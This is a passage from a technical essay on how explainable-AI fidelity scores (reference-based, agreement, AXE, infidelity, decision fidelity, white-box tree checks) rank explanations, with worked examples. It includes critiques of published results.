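An explanation that doubles every number in the reference scores no better than a blank one, and one that triples them scores as badly as one that reverses every sign. Yet the tripled explanation still shows correctly which features mattered and in which direction, while the reversed one gets every direction wrong. The score also has no lower limit; multiplying the reference by eleven gives −9.

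The penalty for an omission depends only on the size of the omitted number. If the reference were (3, 4, 0.5), an explanation that left out the third feature would score 0.90, even if that feature were the applicant's gender.

Replacing Euclidean length with the sum of absolute values changes the scores for the two single omissions to 0.57 and 0.43, but doubling still scores 0 and reversal still scores −1.

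Schneider and colleagues also falsified explanations by adding proportional noise. They multiplied each reference value Rᵢ by 1 + rᵢ, where rᵢ is a random number between −k and k. The score can't fall below 1 − k, for the following reason. Each feature's error is |rᵢ| × |Rᵢ|, which is at most k|Rᵢ|. If every error is at most k times the corresponding reference value, the length of the whole list of errors is at most k times the length of the reference:

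‖R − H‖ ≤ k‖R‖, so the score is at least 1 − k

Noise of up to 25% therefore leaves a score of at least 0.75, and the score is that low only if every non-zero feature has the maximum error. If all values of rᵢ in the range are equally likely, the average of rᵢ² is k²/3, and the average score is at least 1 − k/√3, or about 0.86 for k = 0.25. This kind of noise can't make an irrelevant feature look relevant, because multiplying zero by the noise still gives zero.

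The score is undefined if the reference contains only zeros, because the formula then divides by zero. In the earlier model, score = 2a + b, this happens for the input a = 0, b = 0. The contributions measured from zero are (0, 0), so the explanation (0, 0) is exactly right but has no score. If the reference is close to zero, a small error can lower the score sharply. For example, if the reference is (0.03, 0.04, 0), an error of 0.05 in one feature lowers the score to 0. An evaluator has to decide how to handle such inputs, and the average score over a data set is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them were left out.

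### From "oracle" to "reference"

In the January 2020 version, Schneider and colleagues called the second measure "oracle fidelity". The measure assumed an oracle that supplies ground-truth explanations, which state the model's reasoning precisely. They acknowledged that such an oracle might not exist, and proposed replacing it with an established method such as LIME or Grad-CAM. They chose Grad-CAM partly because it had reportedly passed basic sanity checks that many other methods failed.

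The later version drops the oracle and measures an explanation's quality relative to an existing method instead of a human gold standard. The formula is the same, but a score of 0.4 now reflects the explanation's distance from Grad-CAM's output, which may itself be inaccurate. The reference explanation automatically gets the maximum score of 1, since its distance from itself is zero.

The later wording is more accurate, as the small model shows. Its slopes (2, 1) and contributions (2, 4) are both correct, but the slopes score only 0.33 if the evaluator uses contributions as the reference. The score is low because the two methods report different quantities, so it doesn't show that the slopes are unfaithful.

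### Top features, ranks and signs

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME, for example, returns the weights of a linear formula, while SHAP divides the prediction among the features. Instead of comparing values, 21 of the data scientists compared which features came top, 18 compared the order of those features, and 19 compared whether each counted for or against the prediction. Sixteen also compared the order of particular pairs, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision.

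Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them look only at the k features with the largest numbers in each explanation, ignoring signs when they pick them:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that the two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts a common feature only if it has the same rank in both.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
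- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.

The other two metrics apply to any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, a standard measure of how similar two orderings are. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

With k = 2 and the reference (3, 4, 0), these measures often disagree with the explanation fidelity score:

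| Explanation | Fidelity score | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Signed rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−3, −4, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 3, 0) | 0.72 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 4, 1) | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Doubling all the values in an explanation doesn't change any of the four scores, which suits readers who ignore the numbers. But swapping the values 3 and 4 lowers rank agreement to 0, and so would swapping 3.99 and 4.

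Krishna and colleagues designed the measures to compare any two explanations, without assuming that either was correct. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, turned them into fidelity scores by replacing one of the explanations with a ground truth. For logistic regression, a transparent model that converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, the ground truth is the model's weights.

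On a data set about home-equity credit, the plain slopes of the output scored 1.000 on all six measures. On feature agreement, LIME scored 0.910, a method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value scored 0.205, and SHAP scored 0.195, only slightly above the 0.149 for random numbers. The slopes of a logistic regression are always proportional to its weights, so they were bound to rank the features correctly. SHAP and the multiplied slopes scored low because they measure contributions, which also depend on the applicant's values, while the benchmark compares them with the weights alone.

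### The objection to fixed references

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that a measure of explanation quality should account for the input and the model, and that these six measures can fail to do either. Their example is a linear model with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The reference explanation is always (0.7, 0.3), so an explanation method scores best if it ranks the features the same way for every input. But local explanations can differ between inputs, as *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) notes.

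The measures also react too little to changes in the model. Any explanation that gives both features positive numbers and the first a larger one gets full marks, whether the model's weights are (0.99, 0.01), where the second feature hardly matters, or (0.99, 0.98), where the two are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to someone choosing between models that make similar predictions. If one model has weights (0.7, 0.3) and the other (0.5, 0.3), the same explanation scores best on these measures for both, which hides the difference the person needs to see.

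A reference can also depend on the input alone, not the model, as when people mark the part of a photograph that a classifier should use. A faithful explanation of the wolf classifier would then score lower for highlighting the snow.

Rawal and colleagues add a third requirement, that a score should not depend on the model's behavior on unrealistic inputs. They propose a measure, AXE, that needs neither a reference explanation nor altered inputs. For each input, AXE takes the n features with the largest numbers in the explanation. It finds the k inputs in the data set that are most similar on those features alone, and predicts the model's output for the original input from its outputs for those k inputs. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

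One example is a model whose output depends only on whether the first of two features is positive. If an explanation names the first feature, the nearest neighbours all have the same output and AXE is close to 1. If it names the second, the neighbours are a mixture of both classes and AXE is about 0.5. For one patient whom a neural network had classified as diabetic, AXE with four features and five neighbours was 1.0 for SHAP's explanation, 0.6 for LIME's and 0.4 for the plain slopes.

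The main test used models built to deceive LIME or SHAP. These models decide real cases by a protected feature, such as race or gender, but switch to a harmless one on the unrealistic inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the resulting explanation names the harmless feature as most important. Rawal and colleagues made ten such models from one data set on lending and two on criminal justice, and checked whether each measure gave higher scores to explanations that named the protected feature. AXE did so for all ten. The prediction gap on important features, one of the perturbation scores in the previous section, failed for three models, and the prediction gap on unimportant features failed for seven. AXE gave every correct explanation at least 0.955 and those naming a harmless feature at most 0.765.

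This is strong evidence against relying on the two prediction gaps when someone may have tampered with the model. It is weaker evidence for AXE in general, because the test favoured AXE. Each model used a single feature for real cases, and neighbours that match on that feature will nearly always have the same output.

An explanation gets a high AXE score if the features it names predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. In the earlier example, the classifier relies on "dull", but "lifeless" always appears with it, so an explanation that names "lifeless" gets the same AXE score as the correct one. Two models that give identical outputs on the data set also get identical scores for any explanation, even if they work differently inside. Once AXE has picked the top n features, it ignores the signs and sizes of their numbers, so (0.7, 0.3) and (0.99, 0.01) score the same. Rawal and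 colleagues criticise the six agreement measures for a similar insensitivity.

### References recomputed for each input and model

The explanation fidelity score uses the reference method's output for a particular input, decision and model as its reference, so the reference changes whenever that output does. The score compares sizes as well as ranks. The objection is to a reference that stays fixed when it should change and to a comparison that uses only order and sign, so neither part of it applies to this score.

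In the small model, the contributions from zero are (2, 4) for the input a = 1, b = 4, and (6, 1) for the input a = 3, b = 1. An explanation method that returned (2, 4) both times would score 1 on the first input and 0.18 on the second. Even rank agreement would reveal this error, because the top feature has changed. If the reference uses slopes instead, it is correctly (2, 1) for every input, because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere.

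Researchers were using references of this kind before the objection appeared. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) takes separate reference scores for every input from two transparent models, logistic regression and naive Bayes, and checks how well LIME and SHAP correlate with them. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, do it for models that are not transparent. They also object to judging local explanations by global references. They calculate the reference from the model's own responses:

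gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The images are silhouettes of computer-drawn birds, and a part is a wing, a beak or a tail. For tables of numbers, "without" a feature means with that feature lowered by one step on a grid, so the reference explanation is closer to a slope than to a contribution. The time series classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.63, but each part's contribution to its outputs could still be calculated.

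One of the measures they use to compare an explanation e with the reference g is similarity, Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ). If none of the numbers is negative and each list is scaled to add up to 1, it gives 1 for identical proportions and 0 when the lists have no feature in common. The table scores the explanation (0.7, 0.3) against the weights of five linear models, including those from the objection:

| Model's weights | Rank and sign agreement | Explanation fidelity score | Similarity |
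|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 1 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| (0.99, 0.98) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| (0.02, 0.01) | 1 | −32 | 0.97 |

As Rawal and colleagues say, the agreement measures don't distinguish between the five models, but the other two measures do. The last row shows a drawback of sensitivity to size. The model in that row weighs its features in nearly the same proportion as the first model, but its weights are at least thirty times smaller. If a reader takes (0.7, 0.3) as slopes, the explanation is badly wrong about this model and should get a very bad score. If the reader only wants to know the features' relative importance, the explanation is nearly right and similarity is the better measure.

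The requirement about unrealistic inputs is harder to meet, and recomputing the reference doesn't help if the reference method also relies on such inputs. If LIME were the reference method for one of the deceptive models above, the reference would name the harmless feature, and an explanation that correctly named race would score lower. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduce this risk by including birds with missing parts in the model's training data, so that the altered images resemble images it was trained on.

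Their reference still removes only one part at a time. The earlier film-review classifier needs only one of the words "dull" and "lifeless", so its reference would be (0, 0) and the explanation fidelity score would be undefined.

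## Why do reference explanations get the highest score?

Schneider and colleagues write that reference explanations maximise explanation fidelity "by definition", and they assume that reference explanations also maximise decision fidelity. Only the statement about explanation fidelity follows from a formula, and that statement is not evidence that the reference method describes the model well.

### A distance of zero

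The score is 1 − ‖R − H‖ / ‖R‖, where R is the reference explanation and H is the explanation under test. The distance ‖R − H‖ is zero if H equals R and positive if they differ in even one number. So, as long as R isn't all zeros, the reference explanation scores 1 and every other explanation scores less.

The proof doesn't use any facts about the model, so it works for any reference. Suppose a model computes 2a + b, and an evaluator takes the input a = 1, b = 4 and picks two random numbers, (5, −7), as the reference. Then (5, −7) gets a fidelity score of 1, and the correct contributions, (2, 4), get −0.33.

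Schneider and colleagues accept that their reference method might not be perfect. They assume that the person who receives the explanation trusts the method, meaning that this person understands how it behaves and how its explanations differ from human reasoning. That assumption is enough to measure deception. An operator who promises Grad-CAM's output and shows something else has deceived the recipient, even if Grad-CAM was wrong about the model. Measuring fidelity to the model also requires showing that the reference method is accurate.

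### A perfect score for a false decision

Schneider and colleagues use the words "by definition" when describing how they made explanations for decisions that the model had not reached. For example, an operator might falsely report "negative" for a positive film review. Grad-CAM's unaltered explanation of "negative" still scores 1, because the formula uses the reference explanation for the reported decision.

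One of their example reviews calls a film enjoyable but one of its actors "grossly miscast". An explanation for "negative" could highlight that complaint, and it might be right that the complaint counts towards "negative" in the model. But the praise outweighed the complaint, and the model predicted "positive". The score of 1 reflects only the reasons given for the reported class, not whether the model predicted that class.

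Schneider and colleagues also prove that some false decisions can't be detected from decisions and explanations alone. An operator with a two-class model could reverse every decision and show the reference explanation for the reversed class. An honest operator whose model learned from data with the two labels swapped would report the same decisions and explanations for every input, so nobody who sees only these could tell the operators apart. The paper compares this to someone who always calls cats dogs and dogs cats. A listener would notice only if they knew what a cat is.

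### Recovering the decision from the explanation

Decision fidelity is highest when the classifier g predicts the reference model's decisions without error. The reference explanation in this assumption explains the reference model's own decision, whereas explanation fidelity uses the deployed model and the reported decision, so the reference explanation may not maximise explanation fidelity. For the falsely reported review, the assumption therefore concerns the explanation of "positive", not "negative".

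The assumption has a simple counterexample. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, describe an explanation that is just a full stop for a positive prediction and a comma for a negative one. If these marks encode the reference model's decisions, g can learn the code and never make an error. The explanation then gets the maximum score without giving any reasons, so a reference explanation can at best tie with it.

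Explanation methods can learn such codes without anyone intending it. The method L2X trains two networks together, a selector that picks out pixels and a predictor that classifies the image from those pixels. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, let L2X select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor still named 96% of the digits correctly. Since the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, the selector had classified the image itself and passed on the answer through the position of the pixel it chose.

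Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best solution for a family of jointly trained methods if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training penalises each additional feature. The optimal selector then picks at most one feature per input.

As a check, they propose EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on inputs with randomly chosen features hidden. Because the features are hidden at random, EVAL-X can't learn the selector's code during training. However, Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the label that still get optimal scores from EVAL-X.

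A reference explanation can also do worse than a code. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps of the same photograph, one for a network's evidence that the photograph shows a Siberian husky and one for its evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The two heatmaps look essentially the same. If a reference method produces such maps, they give g almost no information about which class the model chose, and a code consisting of a comma would give it more.

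The assumption can hold for other reference methods. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, designed SHAP so that the attributions and a base value add up to the model's output. If the attributions always refer to the probability of "positive", g only has to add them up and compare the total with the decision threshold. But any other list with the same total then does equally well. In the small model, the contributions (2, 4) add up to 6, and so do the invented numbers (−10, 16).

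Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, warn against a test with this flaw. An evaluator might predict the model's output for a new input by averaging the SHAP totals of nearby inputs and adding the base value. Each total plus the base value equals the model's output for that input, so the prediction is an average of the model's outputs for the nearby inputs. Fabricated attributions with the same totals would produce the same predictions.

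Explanations that differ from the reference by a fixed change, such as the rescaled ones described earlier, can also tie with it if g is capable of undoing that change.

In practice, too, it is a problem that g can ignore the explanation. Schneider and colleagues ran into this with their UsefulnessChecker, which trains classifiers to reproduce a model's decisions from its explanations. They expected deceptive explanations to change the classifiers' accuracy. But the classifiers tended to rely on the text rather than the relevance values, so their accuracy varied little even when the explanations varied a lot. Schneider and colleagues then forced the classifier to use the explanation by reducing each word's representation to a single number and multiplying it by the word's relevance. Even then, a direct statistical comparison of relevance values was much better at detecting omitted words.

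Selbæk and Hammer object to trained classifiers in such tests for this reason. The accuracy depends on both the explanation and the classifier's ability, so two explanations can swap ranks when the evaluator changes classifiers. Their alternative takes each feature's effect from the explanation, adds the effects up, and fits only an overall level. This predictor couldn't learn a code of full stops and commas, but it also can't use any information that the sum doesn't capture.

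If g is unrestricted, the assumption about decision fidelity is false, because a code can score higher than the reference. The assumption is more reasonable if g must use the numbers as a reader would.

### Eight methods and their own standards

An explanation method can also come first because the test repeats the calculation that produced the explanation. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all solve the same kind of problem. Each takes an input x₀, alters it at random, and finds the simple model g that comes closest to the original model f on the altered inputs:

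g* = the g with the smallest average of loss(f, g, x₀, ξ) over random alterations ξ

The simple model is a linear formula, and its weights are the explanation. The methods differ in how they alter the input and which loss they use. Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, while gradient matching compares their slopes. The last column below gives the explanation of score = 2a + b at a = 1, b = 4, with zero as the baseline.

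| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Random noise added | Squared error | (2, 1) |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Gradient matching | (2, 1) |
| Vanilla Gradients | Noise added, shrinking towards nothing | Gradient matching | (2, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input multiplied by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | (2, 4) |
| Gradients × Input | Whole input multiplied by a factor approaching 1 | Gradient matching | (2, 4) |
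| LIME | Random features switched off, nearer inputs weighted more | Squared error | (2, 4) |
| KernelSHAP | Random features switched off, with SHAP's weights | Squared error | (2, 4) |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Squared error | (2, 4) |

SmoothGrad's loss is the average squared distance between the weights w and the slopes of f at the noisy copies of the input. The mean of a set of points has the smallest average squared distance to them, so the best w is the mean slope, which is what SmoothGrad returns. No other linear explanation has a lower loss, just as no other explanation can match the reference on the explanation fidelity score.

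Han and colleagues then tested the methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 inputs, they altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with smaller changes counting as better. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradients × Input did best. When they added random noise, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. The same pattern held when they altered the top-ranked features instead, and for other models and data, so the choice between zeros and noise largely determines which methods score best.

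### No explanation suits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues call the corresponding theorem "no free lunch". Each simple model has a largest loss over all inputs, and d is the smallest of these largest losses, so every simple model has a loss of at least d on some input. Under the theorem, however well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood of an input, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood of that input is at least d.

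The proof uses a neighbourhood built from the straight line between x₀ and the input where the explanation does worst. The neighbourhood contains that input, where the loss is at least d, because d is the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model achieves.

An example is f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, with straight lines as explanations and squared error as the loss. The best single line for the whole range is the constant 0.5, which is off by at most 0.5, so d = 0.25. The tangent to f at x₀ = 0.5 is g(x) = x − 0.25. Within 0.1 of x₀, its loss is at most 0.0001. But at x = −1, f returns 1 and g returns −1.25, for a loss of 5.06.

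The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees only one bad input in the second neighbourhood, not a bad average, and that input may be too far from x₀ for anyone to apply a local explanation to it. It guarantees nothing when d is zero, as it is when f is itself one of the simple models. The experiment with zeros and noise is better evidence that the choice matters in practice, since researchers routinely use both.

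Han and colleagues propose a condition called model recovery, which applies when f is a simple model. An explanation method meets it if some setting of its noise makes the method return f itself. With continuous inputs and a linear model, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients meet the condition because they return the weights. The other five don't, because they return the weights times the input. Han and colleagues recommend methods that meet the condition.

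This recommendation favours slopes over contributions, although both describe a linear model correctly. The five methods fail only because their losses evaluate f at the altered input but g at the random factors used to alter it. Han and colleagues point out that evaluating both functions at the altered input would let all five methods recover a linear model.

The condition does reveal a weakness of methods that only switch features on and off. For example, if f(x) = sin(πx), the output is 0 whether the feature is on (x = 1) or off (x = 0), so these methods assign the feature a contribution of zero. They cannot detect that the output rises to 1 at x = 0.5, however they weight the on and off inputs.

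Grad-CAM, the reference method in the deception experiments, isn't one of the eight. Han and colleagues exclude it along with other methods that they describe as producing attributions independent of the model. That description seems too strong, given the sanity checks that Grad-CAM reportedly passed, but two networks that return identical probabilities for every input can have different Grad-CAM explanations. This can happen because Schneider and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to the class scores that a network computes just before it converts them into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount depends on the input, it can change the slopes from which Grad-CAM builds its explanation. The result about the eight methods therefore doesn't support Grad-CAM's perfect score as a reference, which follows only from the definition.

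### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

Infidelity, the perturbation score from Yeh and colleagues, has a best possible attribution that can be calculated. Infidelity is the average of (I·φ − Δ)² over the perturbations I, where φ is the attribution and Δ is the actual drop in the model's score, f(x) − f(x − I).

This is a least-squares problem. Each perturbation supplies one data point, and the attributions φ are the coefficients of a linear formula, without a constant term, that predicts Δ from I. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each attribution is zero, which gives:

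A φ* = average of (I Δ), where A = average of (I Iᵀ)

The matrix A contains the average product of the reductions for every pair of features. If A has an inverse, there is exactly one best attribution, φ* = A⁻¹ × average of (I Δ). For any other attribution, multiplying out the squares gives:

infidelity(φ) = infidelity(φ*) + (φ − φ*)ᵀ A (φ − φ*)

The last term is a squared distance from φ*, in which the perturbations determine how much each feature counts. Infidelity therefore also compares an attribution with a reference explanation, and adds a constant that no attribution can reduce. But this reference comes from the model's measured outputs, and it ranks first because it is the most accurate linear prediction of those particular drops.

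The best attributions depend heavily on which drops the evaluator measures, as the two "dull" and "lifeless" classifiers from earlier show. The table gives these attributions for the two words in a review that contains both.

| Deletions | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Each word alone and both together, equally often | (1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |
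| The same deletions, with SHAP's weights | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Only both together | Any two numbers that add up to 1 | Any two numbers that add up to 1 |

When the evaluator makes all three deletions equally often, the highest-scoring attribution for either classifier still has an infidelity of 1/9, because each of its predictions is off by 1/3. SHAP gives the deletion of both words infinitely more weight than the other deletions, so the attributions must add up to the full drop of 1, and both classifiers get the same explanation. When the evaluator only deletes both words together, A has no inverse and infinitely many attributions tie for the highest score.

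Yeh and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. Occlusion's explanation scores highest when the perturbations delete one feature at a time, and SHAP's scores highest when they are weighted with SHAP's weights. The slopes score highest when the perturbations make very small changes to one feature at a time. If the only perturbation replaces the whole input with a baseline, all explanations whose contributions add up to the full change in the output score equally well.

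The experiments match the theory. When square patches were removed from CIFAR-10 images, the attribution calculated for that perturbation had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for SHAP and between 13.93 and 16.03 for six gradient-based methods. With SHAP's own perturbations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

A small study with people offers some evidence that doesn't depend on the infidelity formula. Yeh and colleagues combined a picture of a bird or a frog with a caption, then trained one model that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people had to infer from the explanations which half a model used. They were right 88% of the time with the lowest-infidelity explanation and between 47% and 53% of the time with three slope-based explanations. But the design favoured the lowest-infidelity explanation, because its perturbations removed the left or right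 half of the image and people had to choose between the same two halves.

### The model as its own explanation

The model itself is one explanation that gets the highest score without depending on anyone's choice of method. As a surrogate, it agrees with the model on every input and has an R² of 1 wherever the model's outputs vary. Lundberg and Lee say the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, because it represents itself perfectly and people can understand it. People can't understand a deep network, so they need a simpler model that approximates it.

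Rudin uses this to argue against explaining complex models at all. If an explanation were completely faithful to the model, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin concludes that explanations of complex models "must be wrong" somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who can't tell which cases are wrong has reason to doubt the explanation in every case. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can read directly, at least for high-stakes decisions.

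The argument holds for surrogates meant to stand in for a whole model, which is what Rudin means by "explanation". It doesn't show that every explanation must contain a false statement. An explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere or leave something out. For example, the contributions (2, 4) are exactly right about the small model at one input, but they leave out so much that nobody could reconstruct the model from them.

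Selbæk and Hammer calculate the error introduced by one common kind of simplification, the additive explanation, which gives each feature a separate effect and adds the effects up. A well-known example is a set of partial dependence curves. To draw the curve for income, an analyst sets every applicant's income to the same value, leaves their other features alone, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are statistically independent, the sum of these curves, centred on the average prediction, has the smallest average squared error of any additive explanation.

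An additive explanation cannot fully capture the model a + b + ab, where a and b are independent and each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Fixing a and averaging the output over b gives a, so the curve for a is a, and likewise for b. The explanation is their sum, a + b, which misses the term ab. The three terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the explanation accounts for two thirds of the output's variance and its R² is 0.67. No other additive explanation can do better, because no sum of separate effects of a and b is correlated with ab. For the model ab alone, both curves are flat and the best additive explanation is a constant, even though the model uses both features for every prediction.

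The missing third is the share of the model's variance that comes from interactions between features, which Selbæk and Hammer write as 1 − R²_add. They note that replacing the complex model with the best additive one would lose the same share. This gives Rudin's recommendation some support, since a reader who sees only the curves learns no more about the model than an additive model would contain. But the complex model can still use the interactions to predict, which matters if they make its predictions more accurate.

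When features depend on each other, as income and debt usually do, the calculation no longer gives an upper limit. The curves average over combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur, and their sum may not be the best additive explanation. On 13 real data sets, Selbæk and Hammer compared R²_add with the scores of additive predictors they built from three other methods, including SHAP and LIME. In 48% of the comparisons, the other method's predictor scored higher than R²_add.

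## Do other fidelity scores also give correct explanations top marks?

Perturbation scores compare an explanation with the model's outputs instead of a chosen reference, so their definitions don't guarantee that a correct explanation will score highest. Researchers can test this by reading the correct explanation directly from a transparent model, scoring it like any other explanation, and checking whether it gets a perfect score. If it doesn't, either the scoring method is flawed or the explanation isn't correct in the sense that the method tests.

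Evaluators more often use transparent models to test explanation methods. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls this the "White Box Check". An evaluator runs an explanation method on a model with a known decision process and compares the explanation with that process. The framework's examples of suitable models are decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees. Random forests are a doubtful example, and *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) classes them as opaque.

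### Decision trees and synthetic images

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used decision trees to test fidelity scores in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. They reasoned that an explanation taken from a transparent model is identical to the true one, so any score that shows a gap between the two must be wrong. Earlier researchers had tested fidelity scores against lists of conditions a good score should meet, but had not agreed on the conditions.

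The images were 128 by 128 pixels and showed circles, squares and crosses in varying numbers, sizes and positions. One set of 52,000 had black backgrounds, and a second set of 52,000 had photographs of textures behind the shapes. The trees had to predict a number calculated from the shapes in each image:

label = ½ sin(π/2 × circles) + ¼ sin(π/2 × squares) + ⅙ sin(π/2 × crosses)

An image with one circle has the label 0.5, and an image with two circles has the label 0. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained one tree per set on 50,000 images and calculated the scores on the other 2,000. The trees predicted badly, with an average error of about 0.26 on labels between −0.92 and 0.92, but an explanation can still be faithful to an inaccurate model.

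At each node, a tree compares one pixel with a threshold and follows the matching branch, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. The explanation weighted each pixel on this path by impurity, which measures how mixed the labels of the training images were at the pixel's node. A few scattered pixels got positive numbers, and the rest of the 16,384 got zero.

| Score | Result taken as perfect | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
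|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 (0.30) | 0.30 (0.34) |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 (0.29) | 0.49 (0.35) |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 (0.18) | 0.23 (0.16) |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 (23.6) | 86 million (11 billion) |

The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets. The faithfulness estimate is a correlation like the first score, but it changes one region at a time. Region perturbation replaces regions in order of importance and measures how far the output drops. Because none of the four scores was perfect on either set, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that current fidelity scores are not reliable enough for real use.

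Some of the published figures are inconsistent. According to the abstract, the best score deviated from the expected value by 30%, but a mean of 0.79 is 21% short of 1. The 30% may be that score's standard deviation, which was 0.296. According to the text, all four scores were worse on textured backgrounds, but region perturbation rose slightly. The standard deviation of 11 billion is impossible. The largest infidelity on the textured images was 47.8 billion, and values between zero and that maximum with a mean of 86 million can't have a standard deviation above about 2 billion. These errors don't affect the finding that the scores fell short of the values taken as perfect.

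### What the impurity weights measure

The conclusion about reliability depends on the explanation being perfect, and only part of it was. The path is correct, because changing pixels that the tree never reads for an image can't alter the output for that image. But the weights are based on impurity, which describes the training images that reached a node, while perturbation scores test how the output responds to changes in one image.

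A small tree shows the difference. It first reads pixel p and returns 0 if p is off. If p is on, it reads pixel q and returns 0.4 if q is off and 0.6 if q is on. Take an image with both pixels on, and let impurity be the variance of the training labels at a node. Suppose the training labels equal the tree's outputs and half of the training images with p on also have q on.

| | p | q |
|---|---|---|
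| Drop in output when the pixel is switched off | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Impurity if p is on in half of the training images | 0.0675 | 0.01 |
| Impurity if p is on in 1% of the training images | 0.0026 | 0.01 |

Both training sets produce the same tree, with the same output for every possible image. But the explanation ranks p first in one case and q first in the other. If the evaluator switches off one pixel at a time, the faithfulness correlation is 1 for the first set of weights and −1 for the second. The score of −1 is right, since the second set ranks the pixels in the wrong order of effect. (The paper lists the criterion as Gini impurity, which applies to trees that predict classes, although its trees predict numbers. The same objection holds for either measure.)

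Impurity is also never negative, so these explanations can't show that a pixel lowers the output. Both correlations and infidelity use signed changes and penalise an explanation that gets a direction wrong.

The infidelity results show how far off the units were. All labels lie between −11/12 and 11/12, and each leaf returns an average of training labels, so no perturbation can change the output by more than 11/6, or about 1.83. An explanation made entirely of zeros predicts no change, so its infidelity under Yeh and colleagues' formula can't exceed 1.83 squared, or about 3.36. The supposedly perfect explanations averaged 5.99 on black backgrounds, so all-zero explanations would have scored better. On the textured images, an infidelity of 47.8 billion requires predicted changes of around 219,000, when the output can't change by even 2. The model's response to strange images can't account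 for errors that large, so they must come from the explanation's weights.

For region perturbation, 1 is the wrong target. If the score is the average drop in output, as with the area over the perturbation curve, its maximum depends on the image. A prediction of −11/12 can't drop at all, so its maximum score is 0, while a prediction of 0.5 can drop by up to 1.42. We can't tell whether a mean of 0.22 is good or bad without knowing the maximum for each image.

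### Outputs that move in steps

Better weights would not have produced a perfect infidelity score either. Suppose a tree returns 1 if a pixel's brightness is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The pixel's brightness is 1. Infidelity multiplies the pixel's attribution φ by the reduction in brightness to predict the drop in output.

| Reduction in brightness | Actual drop | Attribution needed for an exact prediction |
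|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

No single number fits all three rows. The best compromise, φ = 1.14, still has an infidelity of 0.06. Trees with several nodes also have the problem of combined effects, as in the earlier "dull" and "lifeless" classifiers, both small decision trees. A tree can have an attribution with zero infidelity if the evaluator always sets just one feature at a time to a fixed baseline, but not in general.

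The path is also incomplete, because it lists only the pixels that the tree read for the original image. If a perturbation sends the image down another branch, the tree reads other pixels, to which the explanation gave zero, so the explanation can't predict the output. This often happens with scores that change many pixels at once.

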